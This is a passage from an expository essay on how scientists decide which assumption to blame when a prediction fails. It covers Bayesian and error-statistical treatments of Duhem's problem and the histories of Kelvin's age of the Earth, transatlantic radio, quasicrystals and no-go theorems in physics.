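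Strevens replied that year that his critics had misread his argument for neglecting the other effects of the evidence. His formula correctly measures the effect he set out to isolate, but someone deciding what to believe after a failed prediction needs to know the whole effect. The other effects can be large. In the Moon example, much of the case against the assumption came from the fact that Newton's rivals could not explain the acceleration either.

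Bayesians can defend some repairs to a theory that look like excuses, whichever formula they use. Gershman (2019) uses the Bayesian account to explain why theories resist contrary evidence. He points out that rescuing a belief with an extra assumption, which psychologists often regard as a flaw in human reasoning, can also lead to discoveries such as that of Neptune.

### Mayo's objection

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (1997) thinks the Bayesian solution does not solve the problem. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* compares it to a homework exercise in which the student is told whether scientists blamed the theory or the assumption, and has to find probabilities that justify their choice. Swapping the probabilities given to the theory and the assumption moves the blame from the assumption to the theory. A Bayesian can thus excuse any favoured theory by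 giving it a high enough starting probability and its rivals a low enough chance of explaining the result.

Mayo's example is Sir Oliver Lodge, a physicist who believed that he could communicate with his dead son through the ether, which he thought filled space. During an eclipse in 1919, British astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted twice the deflection that Newton's did, and the astronomers concluded that Einstein's figure was right. Lodge was so confident in a Newtonian ether that, by Dorling's method, he should have been almost certain that something other than the Sun's gravity caused the deflection beyond Newton's figure.

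But physicists spent about three years examining the other explanations one by one, rather than settling the question by how strongly anyone believed in Newton. Anderson, for instance, proposed that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent the light like a lens. His critics showed that this required a large temperature drop that nobody had observed, and that the effect would have been far too small anyway.

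Einstein's supporters had to meet the same standard. One set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, agreed with Newton's prediction. Arthur Eddington and others rejected them because the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. When the observers developed the plates, they recorded a serious change of focus, and to estimate the deflection by the usual method they needed to know any such change to within 0.03 millimetres. Newton's many defenders had a strong motive to object but could not fault the argument.

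Mayo concludes that scientists should test each assumption separately and severely. A claim passes a severe test if it fits the result and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. She accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor, but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other cause of the symptoms or working out how probable each is. On her view, Dorling's method is unreliable because it makes A too easy to blame when A is true. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a similar view from Popper's side, and argues that scientists can measure how well an auxiliary assumption has stood up to tests and use that measure to decide what to do.

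A Bayesian can accept most of this. A severe test is one whose result is much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and Bayes' rule turns such a result into a large change in probability. The imaginary test that raised the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.99 was severe in this sense. Dorling didn't think his method could be used to excuse every theory either. He wrote in 1979 that he meant to attack the "cavalier attitude" to refutations. Ignoring a refutation is rational, he wrote, only if the theory is substantially more likely to be true than false and no plausible rival explains the result.

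Mayo's method also has a gap, because a severe test alone does not show how much to trust a claim that passes it. Suppose someone blames a failed prediction on a disturbance that has one chance in a thousand of being real, and tests for it with an instrument that always detects such a disturbance but gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is none. After a positive result, the disturbance has only about a 9% chance of being real. Calculating that figure requires a starting probability.

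Mayo is nevertheless right that the calculation has limits. In Dorling's example, the probability of the assumption drops to 0.003 although nobody has examined the Earth's rotation. If the starting probabilities are sound, astronomers should expect to find something slowing the Earth down, but they still have to look for it. Someone with Lodge's convictions could also follow Bayes' rule and start with probabilities so extreme that no realistic amount of testing would change his mind.

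### When the calculation misleads

The calculation is easiest to abuse when someone chooses the starting probabilities after the event. Dorling's method requires estimating the odds that a scientist, supposing Newton was wrong, would have given on the Moon's acceleration before anyone discovered it. Mayo says she has no idea how to assign such odds, and a historian who already knows the outcome may choose figures that make the scientists look reasonable.

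In 1815, William Prout proposed that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured as 35.83 instead of 36, and Prout blamed the measurements. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach gave his hypothesis a starting probability of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements 0.6. *The Duhem Problem* reports that, on their figures, the chlorine result lowers the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.878, and the probability that the measurements were accurate to 0.073. If the hypothesis starts at 0.7, it falls to 0.65. Prout was in fact wrong, and chemists on the Continent had doubted him from the start. The calculation shows that someone as confident as Prout could blame the measurements without contradiction, but it doesn't show that his confidence was justified.

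Treating dependent assumptions as independent causes a different error. Suppose a prediction rests on a law with probability 0.95 and ten auxiliary assumptions, each with probability 0.97. If the ten are independent, the chance that all hold is only about 0.74, and a failed prediction lowers the law's probability to about 0.83. If they all depend on the same calibration, so that either all are true or all are false, the chance that all hold is 0.97, and a failed prediction lowers the law's probability to about 0.36.

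The law and the assumption can also depend on each other. In the table's second case, people might trust A mainly because T implies that it is very likely. If A has probability 0.999 when T is true and about 0.82 when T is false, its overall probability is still 0.99, but the event lowers the probability of T to about 0.02 instead of 0.16. The drop is larger because A is very unlikely to be false if T is true.

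The hardest problem is that nobody has thought of all the alternatives. To find y, a Bayesian has to estimate how probable the event would be if the theory were false, and "the theory is false" covers every other theory, known or unknown. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. Many of his examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. If he is right, scientists should give unknown rivals a higher probability than they usually do.

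In Mercury's case, the result depends heavily on how belief is divided among the rivals to Newton's law. Imagine an astronomer in 1900 who gives the law a probability of 0.9 and, after decades of failed searches, gives 0.99 to the assumption that no unseen matter is pulling on the planet. If he follows Dorling and assigns 2% of his belief in rival theories to those that would produce the extra advance of Mercury's perihelion, the probability of Newton's law falls to 0.75. If he assigns them 10%, it falls to 0.45. He would have had no good way to choose between the two percentages, because general relativity, which explained the advance, was still fifteen years away.

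Bayes' rule also doesn't cover how to add a new theory to the list. When Einstein proposed general relativity, physicists had to move some probability from existing theories to his before they could apply the rule. The rule works on two rivals once both exist and have made their predictions, so *The Duhem Problem* goes too far in arguing that, because of this gap, the Bayesian scheme fails when scientists most need help, in a contest between major theories. The problem arises earlier, when the accepted theory has no serious competitor and every anomaly seems to be the fault of some other assumption.

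Hempel's proviso, that the calculation leaves out nothing relevant, raises the same difficulty. A scientist who says that something is impossible cannot easily estimate the probability that the proviso holds, because the process that would prove him wrong may be one that nobody has described. Anyone who bases a forecast on his claim still has to estimate that probability.

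## A process left out of the calculation: Kelvin's age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the heat leaking out of the ground to put limits on the age of the Earth, with a maximum of 400 million years. Most leading British geologists were then uniformitarians. They held that the processes shaping the landscape today had always worked at much the same rate, and many of them set no limit on the time available. Kelvin recalled that when he asked one of them, Andrew Ramsay, in 1867 whether geological history could have lasted ten billion years, Ramsay said yes.

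Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection also needed a long past. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, describes how Darwin's ally Thomas Henry Huxley argued the geologists' case in 1869 but found he had no real answer to Kelvin's physics. Yet the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than ten times Kelvin's upper limit.

### Dating a planet by its heat

The ground gets hotter with depth, and heat flows from hot to cold, so the Earth is losing heat. Kelvin supposed that it had begun as molten rock, had solidified at a uniform high temperature, and had been cooling through its surface ever since. Joseph Fourier had shown in 1822 how heat moves through a solid by conduction:

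∂T/∂t = κ ∂²T/∂z²

Here T is the temperature, t the time, z the depth and κ the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly temperature differences even out in a material. If the rock starts at a temperature ΔT above that of the surface, and the surface stays cold, the solution is

T = ΔT erf(z / 2√(κt))

where T is now measured from the surface temperature and erf, the error function, rises from 0 at the surface to nearly 1 deep down. Its slope at zero is 2/√π, so the temperature gradient at the surface is

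G = ΔT / √(πκt)

and the age is

t = ΔT² / (πκG²)

The gradient falls with time because the cooled layer thickens. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) explains this with a roast turkey moved from the oven to the freezer. After 5 minutes the outer centimetre has cooled, and after 20 minutes the outer two centimetres, so the same drop in temperature extends over twice the distance and the gradient has halved. One can therefore use the gradient to calculate how long the turkey has been in the freezer.

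Kelvin took a gradient of 1 °F per 50 feet, or about 0.0365 °C per metre, as a rough average of measurements from several parts of the world. From experiments on melting rock he took a starting temperature of 7,000 °F, about 3,900 °C, and laboratory measurements gave him a diffusivity of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s. Then

t = 3,900² / (π × 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0365²) ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁵ seconds

which is about 96 million years. Kelvin's own figure in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* was 98 million. He admitted that he knew very little about how rock behaves at high temperatures, and so he gave wide limits of 20 million and 400 million years.

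The formula treats the Earth as flat and infinitely deep, but this introduces little error because the cooled layer at 96 million years is only about 107 kilometres thick, compared with the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometres. Allowing for the curvature changes the age by about 3 per cent.

By the 1890s Kelvin had narrowed his range. Carl Barus, at a laboratory connected with the United States Geological Survey, had found that diabase, a rock similar to basalt, melts at less than 1,200 °C. The calculated age depends on the square of the starting temperature, so this correction alone would have cut it to roughly ten million years. Allowing for pressure, which raises the melting point, increased the figure again, and the American geologist Clarence King arrived at 24 million years. In 1895 Kelvin said that his result was close to King's. Better data had made the estimate more precise but less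 accurate, because none of the new measurements tested Kelvin's model.

### What the law allowed

Conservation of energy, the law Kelvin relied on most, sets a much higher limit on the Earth's age. If the whole Earth began at 3,900 °C and could deliver all its heat to the surface, it could sustain its present rate of heat loss for RΔT/(3κG), where R is the Earth's radius. With Kelvin's numbers, this is about six billion years. His estimate is about sixty times smaller because in his model only the outermost hundred kilometres or so have had time to cool, and nearly all the Earth's heat remains below that layer.

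Kelvin's calculation assumed that heat travels through the Earth only by conduction, and he had good evidence for this. If the Earth were liquid under a thin crust, the pull of the Moon and Sun would deform it, but he calculated that the Earth as a whole was more rigid than a globe of glass, and probably more rigid than one of steel. Experiments had also shown that melted granite and slate shrink by about a fifth when they solidify. A solid crust would therefore be denser than the liquid below, and would break up and sink, so Kelvin thought it most likely that the Earth had solidified from the centre outwards. If the rock inside the Earth could not move, it could not carry heat upwards by convection, as soup does in a heated pan.

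Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age seemed to confirm his result for the Earth. Gravity, which releases heat as matter falls together, was the only plausible source of the Sun's energy then known, and Kelvin calculated that it could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. Stacey (2000), in *Kelvin's age of the Earth paradox revisited*, argues that the assumptions behind the cooling calculation were so insecure that it would have carried little weight without this agreement.

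### Perry changes one premise

Kelvin had told Ramsay that he could follow the physicists' reasoning perfectly well if he gave his mind to it. John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, did so and found the flaw in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin in private and, when that failed, published his argument in *Nature* in 1895. He wrote that he had always told geologist friends it was hopeless to look for a slip in Kelvin's arithmetic, so he examined the assumptions instead.

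Perry kept Fourier's law and let heat move more easily at depth than near the surface. In his simplest version the Earth has a solid lid of thickness L, which conducts heat as Kelvin supposed, over an interior that mixes so well that it has the same temperature Tᵢ throughout. The gradient in the lid is Tᵢ/L. The heat passing through the lid must equal the heat the interior loses, which gives

dTᵢ/dt = −(3κ / RL) Tᵢ

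The interior therefore cools exponentially, and the surface gradient after a time t is

G = (ΔT / L) exp(−3κt / RL)

With a lid 50 kilometres thick over a mixed interior and all of Kelvin's numbers, the temperature gradient starts at 78 °C per kilometre and takes about 2.1 billion years to fall to the observed 36.5. With modern values, the measured gradients fit any age up to two or three billion years, according to American Scientist. The mixed interior cools faster than Kelvin's solid one, but the heat it releases keeps the gradient near the surface steep for far longer.

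The result depends heavily on the lid's thickness. With Kelvin's numbers, a lid 100 kilometres thick gives an age of only about 370 million years. Perry also knew that no real interior mixes perfectly. With help from the mathematician and electrical engineer Oliver Heaviside, he repeated the calculation for an interior that carries heat about 100 times as well as the lid, and still got billions of years for a lid a few tens of kilometres thick. In *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (GSA Today, 2007), the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter compare this factor of 100 with modern estimates that convection in the mantle, the thick layer of rock below the crust, carries 30 to 100 times as much heat as conduction would.

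Perry showed that the heat escaping from the Earth was consistent with an age of billions of years, though he did not show that the Earth was that old. His argument removed the justification for Kelvin's upper limit before anyone had measured the true age.

To make the idea acceptable, Perry had to explain how rock as rigid as steel could flow. He appealed to a demonstration Kelvin was fond of, in which a layer of shoemaker's wax lay on water with corks beneath it and bullets on top. Nothing seemed to happen at first, but after a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk to the bottom. Perry argued that the Earth's interior could likewise resist the tides, which pull one way for only a few hours, and still give way to forces that last a billion years. Kelvin's evidence for rigidity was sound but covered only short periods, whereas his calculation required the rock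 to stay rigid for the planet's whole history.

### Kelvin's answer

Perry had argued that heat moves more easily at depth, both because of convection and because hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. In *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin disputed the argument about conduction. Perry had assumed that conductivity rises by 75 per cent for every 100 °C. Kelvin cited experiments by Robert Weber that found practically no change in basalt and marble and a fall in rock salt and quartz. Kelvin's own first tests on slate and sandstone also pointed to a fall. He also objected to Perry's mathematics, which Perry had by then corrected.

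Kelvin was right about the conductivity of rock, but he did not mention convection, Perry's other criticism, and few people noticed the omission. Wilson (2007) claims that Kelvin avoided discussing Perry's criticisms altogether, which is too strong, since he spent most of the letter on conductivity. *On the Age of the World*, an article from the same year as the letter, took Kelvin's experiments as almost certain proof that Perry's hypothesis about conductivity lacked support, and concluded that geologists would have to manage with even less time than before.

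### Radioactivity gets the credit

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay releases heat. The physicist Ernest Rutherford lectured on the subject the next year with Kelvin in the audience. By his own account, Rutherford avoided an awkward moment by saying that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age only on condition that nobody discovered a new source of heat, and Kelvin beamed. Rutherford told the story often, and most people have since blamed Kelvin's mistake on his ignorance of radioactivity. Burchfield writes that its discovery "destroyed the basis for Kelvin's calculations".

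England, Molnar and Richter tested this account by adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's own model and found that it made little difference. Radioactive decay produces about 2 × 10¹³ watts inside the Earth, roughly half of all the heat flowing out, but this heat is spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface from only the outer 100 kilometres, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. The heat produced there adds about 2 milliwatts per square metre to a flow of 40 to 80.

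Radioactive elements are also concentrated in the continental crust, where their effect is larger. Subtracting the heat they produce near the surface lowers the average continental heat flow from about 60 milliwatts per square metre to about 40. With modern values for the other quantities, Kelvin's formula then gives 96 million years instead of 43 million, which is still far less than a billion.

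In a published comment, Anne Hofmeister and Robert Criss argued that Perry had repeated Kelvin's error of using equations unsuited to a large sphere. They also argued that rock deep in the Earth conducts heat about as well as rock near the surface, and that the figure for radioactive heat was out of date. England, Molnar and Richter answered that Perry's high conductivity represented the effect of moving rock, so measurements of stationary rock were irrelevant. They added that radioactive heat would barely change Kelvin's result, whichever side's figure was used.

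The reply is right about the main issue. Hofmeister and Criss had repeated Kelvin's 1895 objection with better measurements, and it fails for the same reason. The correction for the Earth's curvature is also too small to rescue a limit of 100 million years. Criss and Hofmeister later calculated, in *Conductive cooling of spherical bodies with emphasis on the Earth*, that conduction has removed heat from only about the outermost 1,000 kilometres over geological time. They also dispute that the lower mantle convects at all, but their figure supports the point that conduction alone leaves most of the Earth's heat in place.

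### One change at a time

We can find out which premise was responsible by changing each one separately and recalculating. The table starts from Kelvin's 1862 values and makes one change in each row.

| Change to Kelvin's model | Age it gives | Is the change correct? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 million years | |
| Start at 1,300 °C instead of 3,900 °C | about 11 million years | Roughly |
| Add radioactive heat, spread evenly through the mantle | just under 100 million years | Yes, apart from the extra in the crust |
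| Let conductivity and heat capacity rise by 50 per cent per 100 °C | over 10 billion years | No |
| Let the interior mix below a 50-kilometre lid | about 2 billion years | Yes, approximately |

A premise is responsible for a wrong conclusion only if it is false and correcting it would change the conclusion. Kelvin's assumption that the Earth had no undiscovered source of heat was false, but correcting it does not overturn his limit on the Earth's age. His assumption that hot rock conducts heat no better than cold rock would have ruined the calculation if it had been badly wrong, but it was accurate enough. Only his assumption that the Earth's interior was rigid meets both conditions.

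Recalculation can show that a change would be enough to remove the conflict, but separate evidence has to show that the change is real. In 1895 Perry's evidence was little more than the slow closing of mine passages and the folding of rocks. Changing one premise at a time can also miss premises that matter only in combination. For example, radioactive heat makes little difference if the interior is rigid, but a circulating mantle carries that heat to the surface, where it supplies about half the present heat flow and slows the cooling.

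Kelvin also assumed that the Sun had no unknown source of energy, and in this case the assumption did cause his error, because the Sun runs on the fusion of hydrogen into helium. Radioactivity contributes almost nothing to the Sun's output, so its discovery did not correct the estimate. Stacey therefore argues that the conflict between physics and geology ended only when physicists recognised fusion in the 1930s. Kelvin's estimates for the Earth and the Sun had agreed even though each left out a different process.

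Giving radioactivity the credit also hindered later work in geology. For the first half of the twentieth century, many geologists held that continents could not move sideways because the solid Earth beneath them could not flow. This view rested on the premise that Perry had already attacked. Geologists accepted continental drift in the 1960s, and American Scientist suggests that they might have done so decades earlier if they had understood his argument.

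### Radio across the Atlantic

Radio engineers soon met a similar limit. In December 1901 Guglielmo Marconi reported that he had heard, in Newfoundland, the three dots of the letter S from his transmitter in Cornwall, some 3,400 kilometres away. Over that distance the Earth bulges more than 200 kilometres above a straight line between the two stations. Radio waves bend a little around obstacles, an effect called diffraction. But mathematicians calculated that, on a sphere the size of the Earth, the diffracted signal should fall off exponentially beyond the horizon and leave almost nothing to hear in Newfoundland.

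The only evidence for the signal was that Marconi and his assistant said they had heard it, and some engineers still doubt that they did. But in 1902 Marconi recorded transmissions on paper tape aboard a ship more than 2,000 kilometres from Cornwall, so the conflict with the diffraction calculation did not depend on the first report.

Nobody needed to give up the laws of electromagnetism. In 1902 Arthur Kennelly and Heaviside, who had helped Perry, independently suggested that a layer of the upper atmosphere conducts electricity and guides the waves around the Earth. In 1918 the mathematician George Watson confirmed that diffraction around a bare Earth was far too weak to explain the signals. The next year he revised the calculation, as Perry had done for the cooling Earth. He added a reflecting shell overhead, solved the same equations again, and found that the signal weakened with distance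 much as engineers had measured. In 1924 Edward Appleton and Miles Barnett detected waves coming back down from the layer, at a height of about 100 kilometres.

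## A true theorem applied too widely: quasicrystals and impossibility proofs in physics

Perry overturned Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age by changing the model and recalculating. When crystallographers declared five-fold symmetry impossible in a crystal, they relied on a theorem, so there was no calculation to correct. The theorem has a short, faultless proof and remains true despite the discovery of quasicrystals.

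### Why a periodic crystal cannot have five-fold symmetry

A solid is periodic if the same arrangement of atoms repeats at equal intervals in every direction, like a wallpaper pattern. The points at which the pattern repeats form a lattice. In a flat pattern, every lattice point can be reached from any other by taking a whole number of each of two steps, **a** and **b**. The pattern has n-fold symmetry if it looks the same after a turn of 360°/n.

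Suppose that a turn through an angle θ maps the lattice onto itself. It must carry **a** to another step between lattice points, p**a** + q**b**, and **b** to r**a** + s**b**, where p, q, r and s are whole numbers. In terms of **a** and **b**, the rotation is therefore a matrix of whole numbers, with p and s on its diagonal. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is also a whole number. In ordinary perpendicular axes the same rotation has cos θ in both diagonal places, so its trace is 2 cos θ. The trace does not depend on the choice of axes, so

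2 cos θ = p + s

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which leaves five possibilities.

| 2 cos θ | θ | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° or 360° | 1-fold (none) |
| 1 | 60° | 6-fold |
| 0 | 90° | 4-fold |
| −1 | 120° | 3-fold |
| −2 | 180° | 2-fold |

Five-fold symmetry needs a turn of 72°, and 2 cos 72° is about 0.618, which is not a whole number. In three dimensions the trace is 1 + 2 cos θ, which is a whole number whenever 2 cos θ is, so the list of allowed rotations does not change.

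If a flat lattice had five-fold symmetry, turning the shortest step between two of its points by 72° in either direction would give two more steps between lattice points. Their sum would also be a step between lattice points. The sideways parts cancel in the sum, leaving a step in the original direction that is 0.618 times as long. This contradicts the assumption that the original step was the shortest, so a flat lattice cannot have five-fold symmetry.

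Crystallographers call this result the crystallographic restriction. Icosahedral symmetry violates it most severely, because the icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces, has six five-fold axes.

The restriction leaves only 32 ways to combine symmetry axes in a three-dimensional crystal. Every crystal known in the nineteenth century fitted one of them, and Cahn remarks in *Quasicrystals* (2001) that people could take this as proof that all crystals are periodic. From 1912, crystallographers studied solids by diffraction, passing X-rays through them and recording the directions in which the rays scattered. Periodic solids gave sharp spots and glasses gave a blur. To work out where the atoms were, crystallographers assumed that the solid was periodic, and the results usually supported this assumption. The physicist Paul Steinhardt, who took part in what followed, describes in his own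 *Quasicrystals* (2012) how his colleagues gradually came to treat sharp diffraction, order and periodicity as the same thing, although no theorem had shown that they were.

### Shechtman's alloy

On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, who was surveying aluminium alloys at the US National Bureau of Standards, looked at the electron diffraction pattern of a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The spots were sharp, and they had ten-fold symmetry. (A diffraction pattern of this kind looks the same upside down, so a five-fold axis produces a ten-fold pattern.) Patterns taken from other directions fitted an icosahedron. His colleagues were sceptical, and he spent two years checking the result before he published it with Ilan Blech, Denis Gratias and John Cahn in 1984, without an explanation.

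Three statements were now in conflict:

1. The alloy gives sharp spots and has five-fold symmetry.
2. Only periodic solids give sharp spots.
3. No periodic solid has five-fold symmetry.

The third is the theorem, which nobody proposed to give up. Critics of the discovery denied the first, arguing that the five-fold symmetry was only apparent. Steinhardt and his student Dov Levine had already found a reason to deny the second.

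Levine and Steinhardt had been working on the question at the University of Pennsylvania since 1981, without knowing about the alloy. They started from the mathematician Roger Penrose's pair of tiles, which can cover a floor only in a pattern that never repeats, although it is full of five-fold clusters. They identified the kind of order in this tiling, called quasiperiodicity, and built a three-dimensional version with icosahedral symmetry. They filed a patent disclosure in 1983, but it failed because the reviewers thought such materials were unlikely to exist. In October 1984 a visitor showed Steinhardt a preprint of Shechtman's paper, and its diffraction pattern matched one that Steinhardt had already computed.

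Cahn explains quasiperiodicity with the sum of two waves,

f(x) = cos x + cos bx

The sum repeats exactly if b is a fraction such as 3/2, but never if b is irrational. In the irrational case, both waves peak at x = 0, where f is 2, and they never peak together again, though they come close. If b is the golden ratio, about 1.618, the second wave has completed 21.03 cycles when the first has completed 13, and f is back to 1.98. After 89 cycles of the first wave, f is back to 1.9995. Diffraction separates a structure into the wavelengths it contains, and this one contains only two, so it gives sharp spots with nothing in between. The second statement is therefore mathematically false, whatever Shechtman's alloy turned out to be.

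The same function is a slice through a periodic pattern. The function cos x + cos y repeats in both directions, and along the line y = bx it equals f. An icosahedral quasicrystal can be described as a three-dimensional slice through a periodic pattern in six dimensions. The crystallographic restriction still holds in higher dimensions, but it allows more symmetries. In four dimensions, a five-fold rotation can turn one plane through 72° and another through 144°. Its trace is 0.618 − 1.618 = −1, a whole number.

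In 1992 a commission of the International Union of Crystallography proposed defining a crystal as any solid with an essentially sharp diffraction pattern. Under that definition some crystals have five-fold symmetry, but it is still a theorem that no periodic crystal does.

### Pauling's twins

The chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate who had worked out many crystal structures, attributed the symmetry to twinning. Twins are crystals that have grown together at a fixed angle. In cubic crystals certain planes meet at 70.5°, so five wedge-shaped twins fill all but about 7° of a circle. Together they can produce a five-fold pattern even though none of them has five-fold symmetry.

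This was a reasonable idea, and Cahn had thought of it himself when he first saw the pattern. He rejected it because each twin would add its own rows of evenly spaced spots, and the pattern had no such rows. An ordinary crystal with an unusually large repeating unit might also produce a pattern this strange, so the group tried units up to 2.5 nanometres across, but none fitted.

In 1985 Pauling combined the two ideas by proposing twins of a cubic crystal whose repeating unit was 2.67 nanometres across and contained 1,168 atoms. He wrote that there was only one chance in 10,000 that this unit was wrong. Cahn objects that Pauling had fitted it to diffraction from a powder, whose grains point in every direction, and that the unit could not account for the published pattern from a single grain. By 1987 Pauling had switched to a unit of 820 atoms. His *Evidence from x-ray and neutron powder diffraction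 patterns* reported that X-rays and neutrons gave nearly the same width for it, 2.337 and 2.342 nanometres. But these were also powder data, and a unit that large predicts so many possible lines that some will fall close to almost any line observed.

Twinning also implies boundaries between the twins, but nobody has ever detected one in a quasicrystal, according to *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals*. *Field-ion-microscopy contradiction of the quasicrystal model* (Elswijk, Bronsveld and De Hosson, 1988) reports evidence against the twins from a microscope that can image single atoms. Researchers could recognise such twins when they were present. *Electron Diffraction Using Transmission Electron Microscopy* describes a related alloy in which hundreds of small cubic crystals, in only five orientations, together have icosahedral symmetry.

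Steinhardt recalls that Pauling visited his group in 1989, compared his theory with data from a better alloy, and conceded that it would now need unrealistically large repeating units. Pauling then arranged for his own paper and a *Comment* by Bancel, Heiney and colleagues (1989) to appear together. His concession was less complete than Steinhardt's account suggests, since his paper still described the alloys as twins, and in 1991 he was proposing units of about 12,000 atoms. Logically, he could have kept enlarging the unit, because a large enough one can imitate a quasicrystal as closely as anyone likes. These revisions were a clear case of what Lakatos called a degenerating series of repairs.

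Steinhardt thinks historians have paid Pauling too much attention, and that the serious rival to the quasicrystal explanation was an "icosahedral glass", in which clusters of atoms all face the same way but pack together at random. This structure gives nearly sharp diffraction spots. The spots from Shechtman's aluminium–manganese alloy had a measurable width, and researchers could not sharpen them by heating the alloy, because it turned into ordinary crystals. Steinhardt says that even now the data cannot show whether the alloy was a glass of this kind or a quasicrystal full of defects, so the alloy that made quasicrystals famous was rather weak evidence that they exist.

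### Could atoms build one?

By then physicists had a second reason to think that a perfect quasicrystal was impossible. In a periodic crystal, an atom that joins the surface only has to repeat the arrangement next to it. In a quasicrystal, no two atoms have exactly the same surroundings if one looks far enough, so the right place for a new atom seems to depend on distant atoms, but atoms respond only to their near neighbours. Adding Penrose tiles to a cluster at random showed the difficulty, since before long some tile would not fit.

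This argument depended on a step that no theorem supported, from "this way of adding tiles goes wrong" to "every way that uses only nearby tiles goes wrong". In 1988 George Onoda and colleagues, including Steinhardt, found a rule that uses only nearby tiles and grows the tiling without mistakes around a single defect at its centre. Ordinary crystals often grow around a defect too.

The conclusion had already failed in 1987, when An-Pang Tsai and colleagues made an alloy of aluminium, copper and iron that they could cool slowly. Its diffraction spots were as sharp as the instruments could measure, which ruled out the glass model. The alloy refuted the prohibition but did not explain how atoms form such a structure. Onoda's rule removed the justification for the prohibition, but it concerned tiles and did not prove that any real atoms follow it. Either result would have been enough to stop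 a careful physicist from saying that perfect quasicrystals were impossible. *Metallography of Quasicrystals in Al-Alloys* reports that researchers now grow single quasicrystals from the melt, millimetres to centimetres across, with flat faces visible to the naked eye.

### Could nature make one?

Many physicists still thought that quasicrystals were too complicated to be truly stable and formed only at exact compositions in a carefully run laboratory. This view rested on an older belief that the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms is always periodic. Cahn points out that eminent scholars had found this belief plausible but could not prove it, and that the mathematical physicist Charles Radin later showed the opposite for almost any force one might assume between the units of a structure.

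Steinhardt reasoned that if quasicrystals are as stable as crystals, some should occur as minerals. In 1999 he and colleagues began to search a database of over 80,000 powder diffraction patterns, about 9,000 of them from minerals, for any that resembled an icosahedral pattern. The best candidates were all ordinary crystals. Several years later Luca Bindi, of the natural history museum in Florence, joined the search and tested minerals that were not in the database but were similar in composition to known quasicrystals. One was a sample the museum had acquired in 1990, labelled as khatyrkite from the Koryak Mountains in the far east of Russia. Early on 1 January 2009, a grain from it gave an icosahedral pattern. The grain had the same composition as Tsai's alloy.

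Other experts then said that the sample could not be natural because it contained metallic aluminium, which combines so readily with oxygen that geologists did not think it could form in nature. After nearly two years of laboratory work and an expedition to Chukotka for more samples, the team concluded that the rock was part of a meteorite about 4.5 billion years old. Some of the quasicrystal lay inside stishovite, a mineral that forms at very high pressure, so the quasicrystal had probably formed in a collision in space.

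The meteorite refutes the claim that no quasicrystal forms in nature. Steinhardt also takes it as evidence for his original theory that quasicrystals are as stable as crystals, because the grains' compositions matched to within one per cent even though the minerals around them differed. That inference is weaker because he believes the grains cooled rapidly after a shock, and rapid cooling is also how Shechtman made an alloy that was not stable.

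### What an impossibility theorem leaves open

Crystallographers turned a piece of geometry into a prohibition. Physicists have also proved theorems for the very purpose of prohibiting something. An *impossibility theorem*, which physicists call a no-go theorem, is a proof that a stated goal cannot be met under stated assumptions. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides such a result into parts:

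- a goal G;
- physical assumptions P;
- a mathematical structure M, which represents those assumptions;
- a framework F, which may be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a simplified model;
- sometimes, background physics B that nobody wants to give up.

The theorem shows that G, P and M cannot all be true. People usually conclude that G is impossible, but, as with Duhem's failed predictions, the theorem does not show which of the three to give up. For quasicrystals, G was a solid with sharp diffraction spots and five-fold symmetry, P was that its atoms are ordered, and M, which turned out to be the false assumption, was that ordered atoms form a periodic lattice. Theorems about AI systems, where M is a formal model of the machine, also leave open which part to give up.

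Dardashti thinks people examine the mathematical structure of an impossibility proof (M) less than its other parts. Experiments can support a physical assumption such as the conservation of energy, but they seldom single out one mathematical structure as the only way to express it. He warns that nobody can check every alternative, because there is no complete list of mathematical structures.

### Supersymmetry

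His main example comes from particle physics. External symmetries concern space and time. For example, an experiment gives the same result if someone moves or rotates it. Internal symmetries concern the kinds of particle, such as the symmetry by which the strong nuclear force acts the same way on protons and neutrons. In the early 1960s physicists hoped to merge the two types of symmetry into a larger one. One motive was to explain why the masses of the proton and the neutron differ by about 0.14 per cent, when they should be exactly equal if the two types are independent. (The difference turned out to come from the quarks inside them.) Another was to unite particles of different spin in a single family.

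A series of theorems stood in the way. William McGlinn proved a simple one in 1964, and Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh a more general one in 1965. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved the strongest, within a theory that relates the particles going into a collision to those coming out. They listed five assumptions, such as that there are finitely many types of particle below any given mass, and that any two particles scatter off each other at almost every energy. From these it follows that the external and internal symmetries can only sit side by side. In symbols, if A is a transformation of the first kind and B one of the second, then

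AB − BA = 0

so it makes no difference which comes first. Coleman and Mandula called one of their assumptions "both technical and ugly" and hoped that somebody would weaken it. According to Dardashti, the theorem instead ended most of the work on the problem.

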